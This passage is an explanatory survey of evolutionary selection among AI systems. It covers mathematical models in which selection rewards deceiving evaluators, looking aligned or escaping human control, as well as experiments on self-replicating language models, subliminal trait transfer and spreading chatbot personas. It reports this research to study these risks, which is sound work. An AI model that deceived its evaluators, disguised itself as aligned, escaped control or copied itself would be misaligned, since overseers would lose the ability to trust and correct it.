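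His argument also depends on people continuing to do the maintenance. An agent that had to find its own computing power and left altered copies of itself would be much like the animal with the berry. Over many generations, selection could give such agents something like a drive to survive. A helpful chatbot and a self-replicating agent might run on the same model, so his reassurance depends as much on how people use a model as on the model itself.

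Heylighen thinks the real task is to get language models to apply the ethical values they have absorbed from human writing. But evolved creatures produced that writing, and it contains cruelty and prejudice as well as kindness, so people would still have to decide which values to keep.

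## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Cowen complained in 2023 that Hendrycks had no model of how people would choose among AI systems. Two detailed models of selection among such systems followed in 2026. In the first, AI systems design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each gets. In the second, people and AI systems affect each other's reproduction.

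### Fisher's theorem

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, started from a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection holds that if offspring are exact copies of their parents, the average fitness of a population never falls. Harris derives it from the Price equation by treating fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, Var(f), and exact copying makes the second term zero. The average fitness, f̄, therefore changes in each generation by:

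Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄

A variance is never negative, so the average number of copies can only rise or stay the same. If half the members of a population leave 3 copies each and the other half leave 1, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5 to 2.5. It keeps rising until only the fittest type is left.

With mutation the theorem no longer holds, because most mutations lower fitness. A population may even grow faster on a low, broad fitness peak than on a high, narrow one, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest. Suppose that fitness depends on two traits, and that one peak has a height of 3 but is only as wide as a typical mutation, while another has a height of 2 and is five times as wide. By Harris's formula, a population eventually grows 1.15-fold per generation on the high peak and 1.64-fold on the broad one, because most offspring born on the high peak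 land far down its sides.

### Programs that design their successors

Genetic mutations are mostly small, and later mutations can reverse them. An AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it, so Harris replaced mutation with a branching tree of possible programs. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors, and no program appears twice. People can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power to give its descendants. Harris uses this allocation as the program's fitness.

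The amount of program n in the next generation is:

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the present amount of program m, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n. For example, if a program has a fitness of 2 and designs X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, ten copies of it would lead to 14 copies of X and 6 of Y.

Fisher's theorem has no general counterpart in this model. For example, if each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the program that designed it, average fitness falls in every generation and can approach zero. Selection cannot prevent this because only one program exists at a time, so all the change is in the transmission term of the Price equation.

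A program's long-run success depends more on its descendants' fitness than on its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but its descendants each have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but its descendants each have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, one copy of A has led to 3 programs, and one copy of B has led to 512. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. When every program has such an exponent, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program dwindles to a negligible share of the population.

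Harris found that average fitness does approach the highest value any program can reach if every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever copies itself. For example, suppose a program with a fitness of 2 makes locked copies 10% of the time, and none of its other descendants has a fitness above 1. The locked copies start as 10% of the next generation and make up at least 99% ten generations later.

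The result also requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, a new program can be so successful that its successors outnumber all the older locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless. This can happen repeatedly, so a large share of the population may have zero fitness while the average reaches ever higher values. People could presumably impose a limit by capping the computing power that any program receives.

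A weaker condition requires only that some fixed share of successors be at least as fit as their parents, and it guarantees much less. If that share is 10% and the highest possible fitness is 2, the population's long-run growth factor will be at least 0.2 per generation, so the population could still shrink by four fifths each time.

### Usefulness and deception

High fitness is good for people only if the programs that receive the most computing power are also the most useful. Harris assumed that the usefulness of a population is the average usefulness of its programs. If programs near the highest fitness are useful on average, and no program can do unlimited harm, locking leads to a useful population. But a few very harmful programs can outweigh the rest. If 99.99% of programs each do 1 unit of good and the others each do a million units of harm, the average program does about 99 units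 of harm.

Harris then divided fitness into two parts, one from a program's capability and one from its deception of the people who evaluate it. With locking and a limit on fitness, selection drives both parts to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 3, average fitness approaches 13, and capable but honest programs, whose fitness is 10, become a smaller share of the population.

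This supports Hendrycks's warning that AI systems may spread by appearing more useful than they are, but the proof assumes that programs can combine any level of capability with any level of deception. If good deceivers always lost 4 units of capability, their total would be 9, and the honest programs would win.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people. Automatic marking might not be enough, though, because a model that gives the right answers to an alignment test without meaning them could do well whether a person or a computer marks it. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) examines whether selection by alignment tests favours deceptive beliefs, using simulated models that contribute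 to the next generation in proportion to their test performance.

The programs in Harris's model don't communicate, form alliances or react to what people do. They also can't merge or borrow code, which Müller and colleagues expect to be a major source of variation. Because people set fitness throughout, the model can't show what would happen if a system obtained computing power for itself.

### Shared risk

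The second model extends earlier work on how animals make choices. In *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), the American legal scholar Thomas Brennan and the financial economist Andrew Lo used the way populations multiply over time to explain why animals and people sometimes vary their choices when one option is better on average. Two generations with growth factors of 2 and 4 multiply a population by 8, while two with a factor of 3 multiply it by 9, although the average factor is 3 in both cases.

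Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, imagined animals that nest in a valley (action a) or on a plateau (action b). In three quarters of generations the weather is sunny, and a nest in the valley produces 3 offspring while one on the plateau produces none. In the remaining quarter it rains and the valley floods, so a nest on the plateau produces 3 offspring and one in the valley produces none. Each type of animal has an inherited probability, f, of choosing the valley.

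Animals that always choose the valley average 2.25 offspring, more than any other type. But they all face the same weather, so the first rainy generation kills all their young. A type that chooses the valley with probability f grows by a factor of 3f in sunny generations and 3(1 − f) in rainy ones. Its long-run growth factor is:

(3f)^0.75 × (3(1 − f))^0.25

This is highest, at about 1.71, when f is 0.75. It falls to 1.56 when f is 0.9 and to zero when f is 1. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, each type began with ten animals. Those that always chose the valley (f = 1) numbered almost 16 million by the 13th generation and were extinct in the 14th. The type with f equal to 0.75 had only about 31,000 members in the 13th generation but 174 million in the 25th.

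The result depends on shared risk. If each animal had its own weather, about three quarters of valley nests would succeed in every generation. Animals that always chose the valley would then multiply fastest, with a growth factor of 2.25, compared with 1.875 for those with f = 0.75.

### When selection favours helping people

Lo and his MIT colleague Chaoyi Zhao used this model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They treat a family of AI models as a lineage and each fixed amount of computing power in it as a member, which they call an instance. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year. Instances in a lineage share the same weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable all of them.

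An instance can either spend a share c of its resources on helping people, which Lo and Zhao call the aligned action, or spend everything on replication, which they call self-directed. In a normal generation a self-directed instance leaves m new instances. With probability p, a shock hits the lineage, and each instance then leaves h_A new ones through its own ability to recover, plus h_H if people restore it. People restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. The average numbers of new instances are:

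| | Shock | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Helping people therefore works like insurance, because it costs something in normal times and pays after a shock. If s is more than one half, selection favours lineages that take the aligned action with this probability:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

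Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage gets without giving anything up, when people restore self-directed instances by mistake. The third reflects the lineage's own ability to recover.

Suppose that shocks occur in 5% of generations and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people never make mistakes and AI systems cannot recover alone, selection favours helping 50% of the time. If people are right only 90% of the time, the figure falls to 38%. If AI systems also have a fifth of the capacity that people have to restore them, it falls to 14%.

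If people restore both kinds equally often, selection favours AI systems that don't help people at all, however much they depend on people. A lineage that helps people may make them better able to maintain computers, but its rivals also benefit, without having to help.

People can also reward aligned instances in normal times. If a reward adds a share B to an instance's normal output of new instances, selection favours constant helping when (2s − 1)B is at least c. In the example with 90% accuracy, B would have to be at least 12.5%. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to the rule for kin selection, with accurate rewards taking the place of relatedness. Hendrycks was right that kinship gives AI systems no reason to help people, but people can give them another reason by rewarding help.

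The insurance argument assumes that instances in the same lineage act independently. If they all do the same thing in each generation, the lineage cannot hedge, and selection favours either always helping or never helping.

### Conditions for coexistence

Selection may favour some help but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at this rate per human generation:

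γ_H + Λ(ν)[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ_H is growth without AI, and f is how often AI instances take the aligned action. β₊ measures the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ measures the harm of self-directed activity. Λ(ν) is the effect of AI, which increases with ν, the number of AI instances per person.

Suppose that AI systems could outgrow the human population even without human help. Both populations then grow indefinitely if f* is greater than f_req, and the human population eventually dies out if f* is smaller:

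f_req = (β₋ − γ_H/Λ_∞)/(β₊ + β₋)

Λ_∞ is the limit that Λ approaches as AI becomes more abundant. If there is no limit and aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, f_req is one third. With the same shocks and costs as before, and if people make no mistakes, selection favours giving people some help as long as AI systems' capacity to restore themselves is less than 53% of people's capacity to restore them. For people and AI systems to coexist, that figure must be below about 18%. Between 18% and 53%, AI systems would still help people, but the human population would eventually disappear.

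In this model, AI systems are less dangerous if they cannot recover from shocks without people. If people become fewer and less able to restore them, shocks also reduce the AI population, and its effect on people shrinks. If that effect is limited, the human population cannot dwindle to nothing.

Selection can also remove the conditions that favour help. A growing AI population may have to share a fixed human capacity for repairs, so each instance gains less from helping. Backup systems of their own may also give AI systems more protection for the same resources, in which case selection favours dropping the help altogether. Checking AI systems carefully also takes effort, while people who don't do it may share the benefits. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone benefits equally, careful people leave fewer descendants and the checking disappears. However, they treat carefulness as an inherited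 human trait, whereas a government could pay for inspectors and change their number within a year.

Luck can decide whether the human population keeps growing. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred. In these simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI instances, which made helping people more worthwhile for AI systems. In 52% of them, AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one of the others, a lack of early shocks let the AI population grow so fast that the human population declined before AI systems could become helpful enough.

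### Penalties and evasion

Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep AI systems domesticated by controlling which ones reproduce. Lo and Zhao tested a version of this in which people cut the reproduction of any system they judge to be self-directed. A system can accept the penalty, comply by actually helping, make itself look aligned, or escape human control. In their example, complying lowers reproduction by 10%, looking aligned by 15% and escaping by 20%. People misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. The table shows each kind's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or penalties.

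| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks aligned | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that range, helping and the occasional mistaken penalty together reduce their fitness more than a reliable disguise would. At a 30% penalty, control is imperfect but compliant systems still do best, which contradicts the rule proposed by Szathmáry's institute that any imperfect control selects most strongly for escape. But the example assumes that a disguise reduces fitness more than compliance does. If it reduced fitness less, compliant systems would never do best.

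Good behaviour may not last once control ends. If people then restore all systems equally often and give no rewards, and helping reduces fitness by 5%, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls by about 5% in each normal generation. After 50 such generations, the ratio is about 8% of its starting value.

The change is slower where selection still favours some help. In three other simulations, the population took a median of between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come close to its long-run behaviour. At six months per generation, that is 300 to 1,100 years, and the rules would have to stay the same throughout. In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao show that AI systems would adapt faster if they passed on what they learned, provided they learned effectively.

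### Premises and missing measurements

Both models support Hendrycks's premise that selection follows what gets copied, not what is good for people. They also support his doubt that AI systems would evolve to be kind merely because people were useful to them. But under these models, whether selection favours selfishness, as he concludes, depends on how people allocate computing power and whom they help. Whether AI systems can be domesticated, as Boudry and Friederich hope, depends on how often people misjudge the systems and how long they stay in control.

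Neither model tests whether AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Harris assumes fixed probabilities of designing each successor, and Lo and Zhao assume that lineages pass on their tendency to help. Nobody has measured how reliably a tendency to help or deceive passes from one generation of AI systems to the next, or how much computing power a system gains by deceiving its evaluators.

Lo and Zhao acknowledge that most of the quantities in their model are hard to estimate. They have no record of the kind of failure that would disable a whole lineage, so even the probability of a shock is a guess. To see how much this matters, they drew 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges, assuming that AI systems could not recover from a shock alone. Selection favoured giving humans enough help to survive in 2.4% of the combinations. A reward worth 20% of an instance's normal output raised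 this to 36.4%. More favourable ranges for shocks, costs, accuracy and the amount of help required raised it to 99.7% without any reward.

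## Experiments on copying among AI systems, 2024 to 2026

The mathematical models of Harris and of Lo and Zhao assume that AI systems pass traits on to their successors. Since 2024 researchers have tested what happens when language models copy text, traits or themselves, though most experiments lack at least one of Lewontin's three conditions (variation, heredity and differences in fitness). In the fullest test, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden asked whether a model can reproduce, whether its offspring inherit mutations, and whether selection then improves them.

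### A model that recites its own recipe

A language model can't normally read its own weights, so Hintze gave each model a genome, a string of text that is also a program. Running the program builds a new model and trains it to recite the same text. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed self-reproducing machines that use a description in the same two ways, by following it and by copying it.

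A sealed software environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the program, prompts the trained model with "Let there be life!" and collects the genome the model outputs. The box treats every genome alike. Mutations arise because a language model picks each character at random, according to the probabilities it has learned, and so occasionally outputs a wrong one.

The first genome was 1,791 characters long and produced a model with about 1.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Hintze collected 20 offspring genomes in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. This rate of about 72% implies roughly one wrong character in 5,400. None of the other offspring produced a working model. One, for example, saved its model under a misspelt name, so the box couldn't find it. By Eigen's reasoning, such a genome lasts only if each model leaves more than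 about 1.4 offspring on average.

Lethal mutations can't show whether offspring inherit changes, so Hintze added 1,027 characters of comments, which the models copy but the computer ignores. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

These models therefore have variation and heredity. But an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genome, so they did not originate by evolution. Hintze also gave nine leading models a description of the box, and five of them wrote working genomes.

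### Selection for better copying

Most changes to a computer program break it, leaving few working variants for selection to act on. Hintze therefore added 48 lines of simple arithmetic, called genes, that together set the model's size and how it trains. Damage to one of these lines usually changes a setting slightly without stopping the program. This adds what Godfrey-Smith calls smoothness, which Ray had also built into Tierra. Hintze deliberately chose poor settings, so that only about 5.5% of the first model's offspring were exact copies.

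A population of 100 such models then competed. Each received 40 units of computing, where a unit is a trillion calculations. A model used part of this for its own training and one unit of the rest for each offspring. Training the first model took 15.6 units, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation without scoring them, so a variant could spread only by using less computing for training or by having more offspring that worked.

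The population nearly died out at first. Only 5.5% of offspring were exact copies, and just 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in the first three generations after the start. By generation 16, the surviving models made exact copies of themselves 92% of the time.

Two mutations explain the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two genes at once. The first made the model larger, and the second made it learn faster. Of the original model's 24 offspring, 2 were exact copies, compared with 12 of 21 for a model with the first mutation and 21 of 25 for a model with both. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

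This experiment meets all of Lewontin's conditions. It also passes Blackmore's strict test for temes, because machines did the copying, varying and selecting, although Hintze set the budget and could stop the computer. But because the copier had obvious faults at the start, the experiment shows only that selection can repair a bad copier, and how much selection could improve a good one remains unknown.

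An earlier population shows how much a population's survival depends on the rules of reproduction. The box chose its parents by how little compute they used for training, regardless of whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation, like the mouse populations that Lewontin described.

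### What selection keeps and what it loses

Hintze next gave three models extra content and followed a single line of descent from each. In every generation, the fittest child replaced its parent, even if that child was less fit than the parent.

The first genome carried a shortened version of *Moxon's Master*, a story by Ambrose Bierce. Fitness depended on copying accurately and with little computation, and the story helped with neither. Over 300 steps, it lost its title and many words, shrinking from 2,141 characters to 1,282. The computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the lineage lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words in a text to one another. A model can recite a fixed string without it. Selection for copying made these models simpler and less capable.

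The second genome carried 100 questions with answers, which also had no effect on fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model could still answer 84. Such drift is expected when nothing removes harmful changes.

The third genome carried a 64-letter strategy for a simple game. The player has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, but it has a blind spot and must remember what it saw a moment ago. Hintze made the training program scramble about one in 16 of these letters and leave the rest of the genome alone, so a child's strategy differed from its parent's in about four letters while its copying program usually stayed intact. At each step the box scored the strategies of 20 offspring and kept the best one that could itself reproduce. The score rose from 47.5% to 80% in eight steps and reached 100% at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

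This was selective breeding, since Hintze chose the game and the box did the scoring. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that directly changed the 64 letters improved about as fast, so the language model gave no advantage as a source of variation. The scrambling program also deteriorated when a mutation at step 97 left it unable to produce three of the twelve letters that strategies use.

### Copying the weights

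People usually copy a model by copying the file that contains its weights, and an AI agent with access to that file could do the same. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models could carry out many of the tasks involved in replicating themselves, and were improving quickly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating without help. Copying the file would not by itself make a model evolve, because every copy would be identical.

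Hintze therefore added mutations to the weights. In this version, offspring inherited the weights themselves, and each model recited a program that copied its weights with random changes. Each model had 10,761 weights, so at the highest of four mutation rates, one in 10,000, a copy had about one changed weight on average. Models that played the block-catching game better had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each rate for up to 5,000 generations.

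The working models improved only from 50% to between 57% and 60% on average. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Most of the text the weights produce is the copying program, so a random change is more likely to break it than to improve the player.

Twelve populations survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the models had begun writing two extra characters that turned the mutation instruction into a comment, so the computer ignored it. Models with this change spread because none of their offspring had lethal mutations. Hintze then gave every exact copy a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations in that experiment died out.

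Computers can copy a file without error, so Dawkins's claim that no copying process is perfect holds for molecules but not for software. Selection can therefore stop evolution in software by favouring perfect copying, at least where most mutations are harmful. However, developers mostly change weights by further training, which is far less destructive than changing them at random. Hintze suggests that a lineage could copy its weights and then train each copy on a collection of texts, which are also inherited and varied. Of the methods, this is the closest to what developers do, but Hintze did not test it.

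### Copying by teaching

The models in these experiments contained almost no information except their genomes. To test whether a more capable model could reproduce, Hintze trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model with 600 million parameters, to recite a genome. The genome contained instructions for creating a child model with random weights and training it on text generated by the parent.

The genome was much easier to copy than the parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, most of the genomes for the child's own offspring worked. After two billion tokens, the child recovered about a third of its parent's margin over guessing on seven standard tests. For example, on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, the child of a parent that scored 65% would score about 38%. The child kept more of the facts in which its parent had the highest confidence,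 and it matched its parent least on text unlike what the parent tends to write.

Hintze measured only one generation. If each later generation also kept a third of its parent's margin, great-grandchildren would have about 4% of the original margin. Producing the child took two days on a rented professional processor or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a population of 100 better-taught children, each trained on ten billion tokens, would take about four and a half years on one such card. Large companies have far more computing power, so computing time is a weaker obstacle for them than the loss of knowledge.

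### The telephone game

Language models also pass on texts that other models have written. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied this with chains of models, each passing a text to the next as in the children's game. They wanted to know whether the texts would converge on attractors, as Sperber thought people's retellings do.

Perez and colleagues set up chains in which the first model rewrote a text written by a person, the second rewrote the first model's version, and so on for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and told the models in each chain either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 rewritings. At every step they measured how rude (toxic), positive,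 difficult to read and long the text was.

To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one:

final = I + s × initial

The line's intercept is I and its slope is s. If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains settle at I/(1 − s), the attractor's position, and the attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose texts that start with 1,000 characters end up with 1,100, and texts that start with 3,000 end up with 1,500. Then s is 0.2 and I is 900, so the attractor is at 1,125 characters and has a strength of 0.8.

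The slope also measures heredity, because it shows how much of an initial difference remains after 50 steps, which in this example is a fifth. If each step loses the same proportion, one rewriting preserves about 97% of the difference, since 0.97^50 is roughly 0.2. A single rewriting can therefore look very faithful even though a long chain loses most of the initial difference.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties, and toxicity soon fell to almost zero. The attractors' positions varied between models. For instance, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them.

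The result of one rewriting often did not predict the result of fifty. When the models were told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's output seemed less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first rewriting, but by the ninth Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. The models tested all date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may have different attractors.

The results support Sperber's claim that reconstruction can produce stable forms without selection. Every text had exactly one successor, so no version could be fitter than another, and all the change was in the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection might still matter if people or programs chose which versions to pass on. For example, texts by the two Llama3 models ended up in two clusters, one positive and one negative. Henrich and Boyd's model implies that a slight preference for one cluster could determine which became common.

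### Traits hidden in numbers

A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that don't appear in that text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

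*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports the same general result from an independent team using models that anyone can download. The team trained each student on 10,000 of its teacher's number lists and compared it with a student whose teacher had no special trait. In the most striking case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician 78% of the time, while the comparison student did so 0.06% of the time. But some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

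Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell number lists by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones, and it did little better than chance. A student can't learn what a panda is from numbers, so it must already have that knowledge. In Boudry's terms, the lists mostly evoke the trait instead of supplying it. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that teacher and student usually had to start from the same model, or a very similar one, for a trait to pass between them.

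In experiments with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model could acquire a preference related to its teacher's instead of the same one, and that these transfers formed clusters. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits could also pass through ordinary language, using paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original sentences, but only two of the five traits it tested passed on strongly.

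Heredity over many generations matters more for evolution than a single transfer. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three Qwen models to prefer owls, then used each as the first teacher in a chain of ten students. Every student began as a fresh copy of the original model and trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the large drop between the first teachers and their students, the trait lost about 10% of its strength per generation on average.

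Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because they produced many usable number lists, so other lineages might do worse. Eight teachers preferred owls equally, but the filter kept 96.5% of one teacher's answers and only 1.5% of another's, because some teachers wrote words instead of numbers. A lineage that began with such a teacher failed to pass the preference on. The filter therefore acts as a selector, though nobody has shown that students inherit their teachers' ability to produce answers that pass it.

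The trait can also persist without appearing in a model's answers. All the students had trained with a standard opening instruction, and when Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. Their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with owls. When the researchers added this difference at high strength to the original model's activity, that model mentioned owls without the instruction in 19% of its answers on average, with a range of 7% to 35% across the three lineages. The trait resembles a recessive gene, which a parent can carry without any visible effect, but Vo and colleagues did not test whether a model that never mentions owls can pass the trait on.

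This form of heredity may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. With a medium-sized addition, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. The effect vanished with very small or very large additions, and also when they trained all the weights. This narrows the conditions under which the effect occurs, but it remains relevant because developers often use LoRA.

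None of these experiments included selection for a trait. Researchers supplied the trait, and each model in Vo and colleagues' lineages had only one successor. The experiments do show that removing every mention of a trait from training data may not remove the trait, which matters for efforts to breed harmful traits out of AI systems.

### Personas that spread through users' posts

The only case outside a laboratory, and the least certain, comes from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It described chatbot characters that seemed to persuade people to spread them. Lopez had looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mainly on Reddit. She called the characters Spiral Personas because many of them talked about spirals and their own awakening.

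In Lopez's account, a user comes to believe that a chatbot has awakened and begins posting messages on its behalf. Some users share "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar characters in other people's chats. Others share "spores", longer descriptions that let a particular character reappear, sometimes in another company's model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* adds that users copy text between two chatbots so that they can converse. It estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds. People who post about their chatbots are the easiest to find, so the share among all users with such characters could be much lower.

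Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced a similar character about half the time. This is weak evidence of copying, because models with similar training may produce such characters whenever a prompt sounds mystical. The timing also suggests a common cause. Cases were rare until a sudden rise in early April 2025, and *The Rise of Parasitic AI* attributes the rise mainly to an update to ChatGPT on 27 March. An update that affected everyone at once could produce many similar characters without any of them descending from another.

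Readers disagreed about how to interpret the post. The researcher Jan Kulveit thought that the personas descended from earlier chatbot characters, such as Microsoft's Sydney, and that Spiralism was a fitter variant. A commenter called nostalgebraist objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who believe a chatbot is conscious and in danger may post its messages out of kindness, in which case they are mistaken about what the chatbot is. This explains their motives, but a text could still spread by exploiting kindness, as chain letters do.

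A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the replicator is the pattern of text that produces a persona, so a friendly persona could belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. It predicts that patterns spread through long private relationships will do less harm than those that only need users to post something, and that distinct strains will appear for different routes of transmission. If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, the essay counts that as evidence against strong selection.

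Different strains could also appear because people have different tastes. Tracing which seeds descend from which, then testing early and late ones on the same model, would give better evidence. If later seeds worked better because they had inherited small changes made to earlier ones, selection would be a good explanation. So far the reports describe copying and variation, but they don't measure heredity or fitness.

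### The cases compared

| Case | Who copies | What varies | What is inherited | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of self-reciting models | The models, with software that runs their genomes | Characters in the genome, through slips | The genome, including viable mutations | Nobody scores them, but they compete under a computing budget that Hintze set |
| Game-playing lineage | The same | Mostly the 64-letter strategy | The genome and the strategy | The software, by a score that Hintze chose |
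| Exact copying of weights | A computer, at the request of a person or an AI agent | Nothing | All the weights | Selection has no differences to act on |
| Random mutation of weights | A program that the model recites | Individual weights, until some lineages stop mutating | The weights, including mutations | The software, by game score |
| Teaching | A child model trains on its parent's text | How much knowledge the child acquires | The genome almost exactly, but only part of the knowledge | Nobody |
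| Telephone game | Language models | Tone, difficulty and length | Some of the original text's features | Nobody, since each text has one successor |
| Traits hidden in numbers | A student model trains on its teacher's output | Which trait appears and how strongly | Often a weaker form of the trait | Nobody selects for the trait, but a filter removes unsuitable answers |
| Chatbot personas | Users and chatbots | Prompts, characters and messages | Uncertain | Probably users, forums and AI companies, though nobody has measured fitness |
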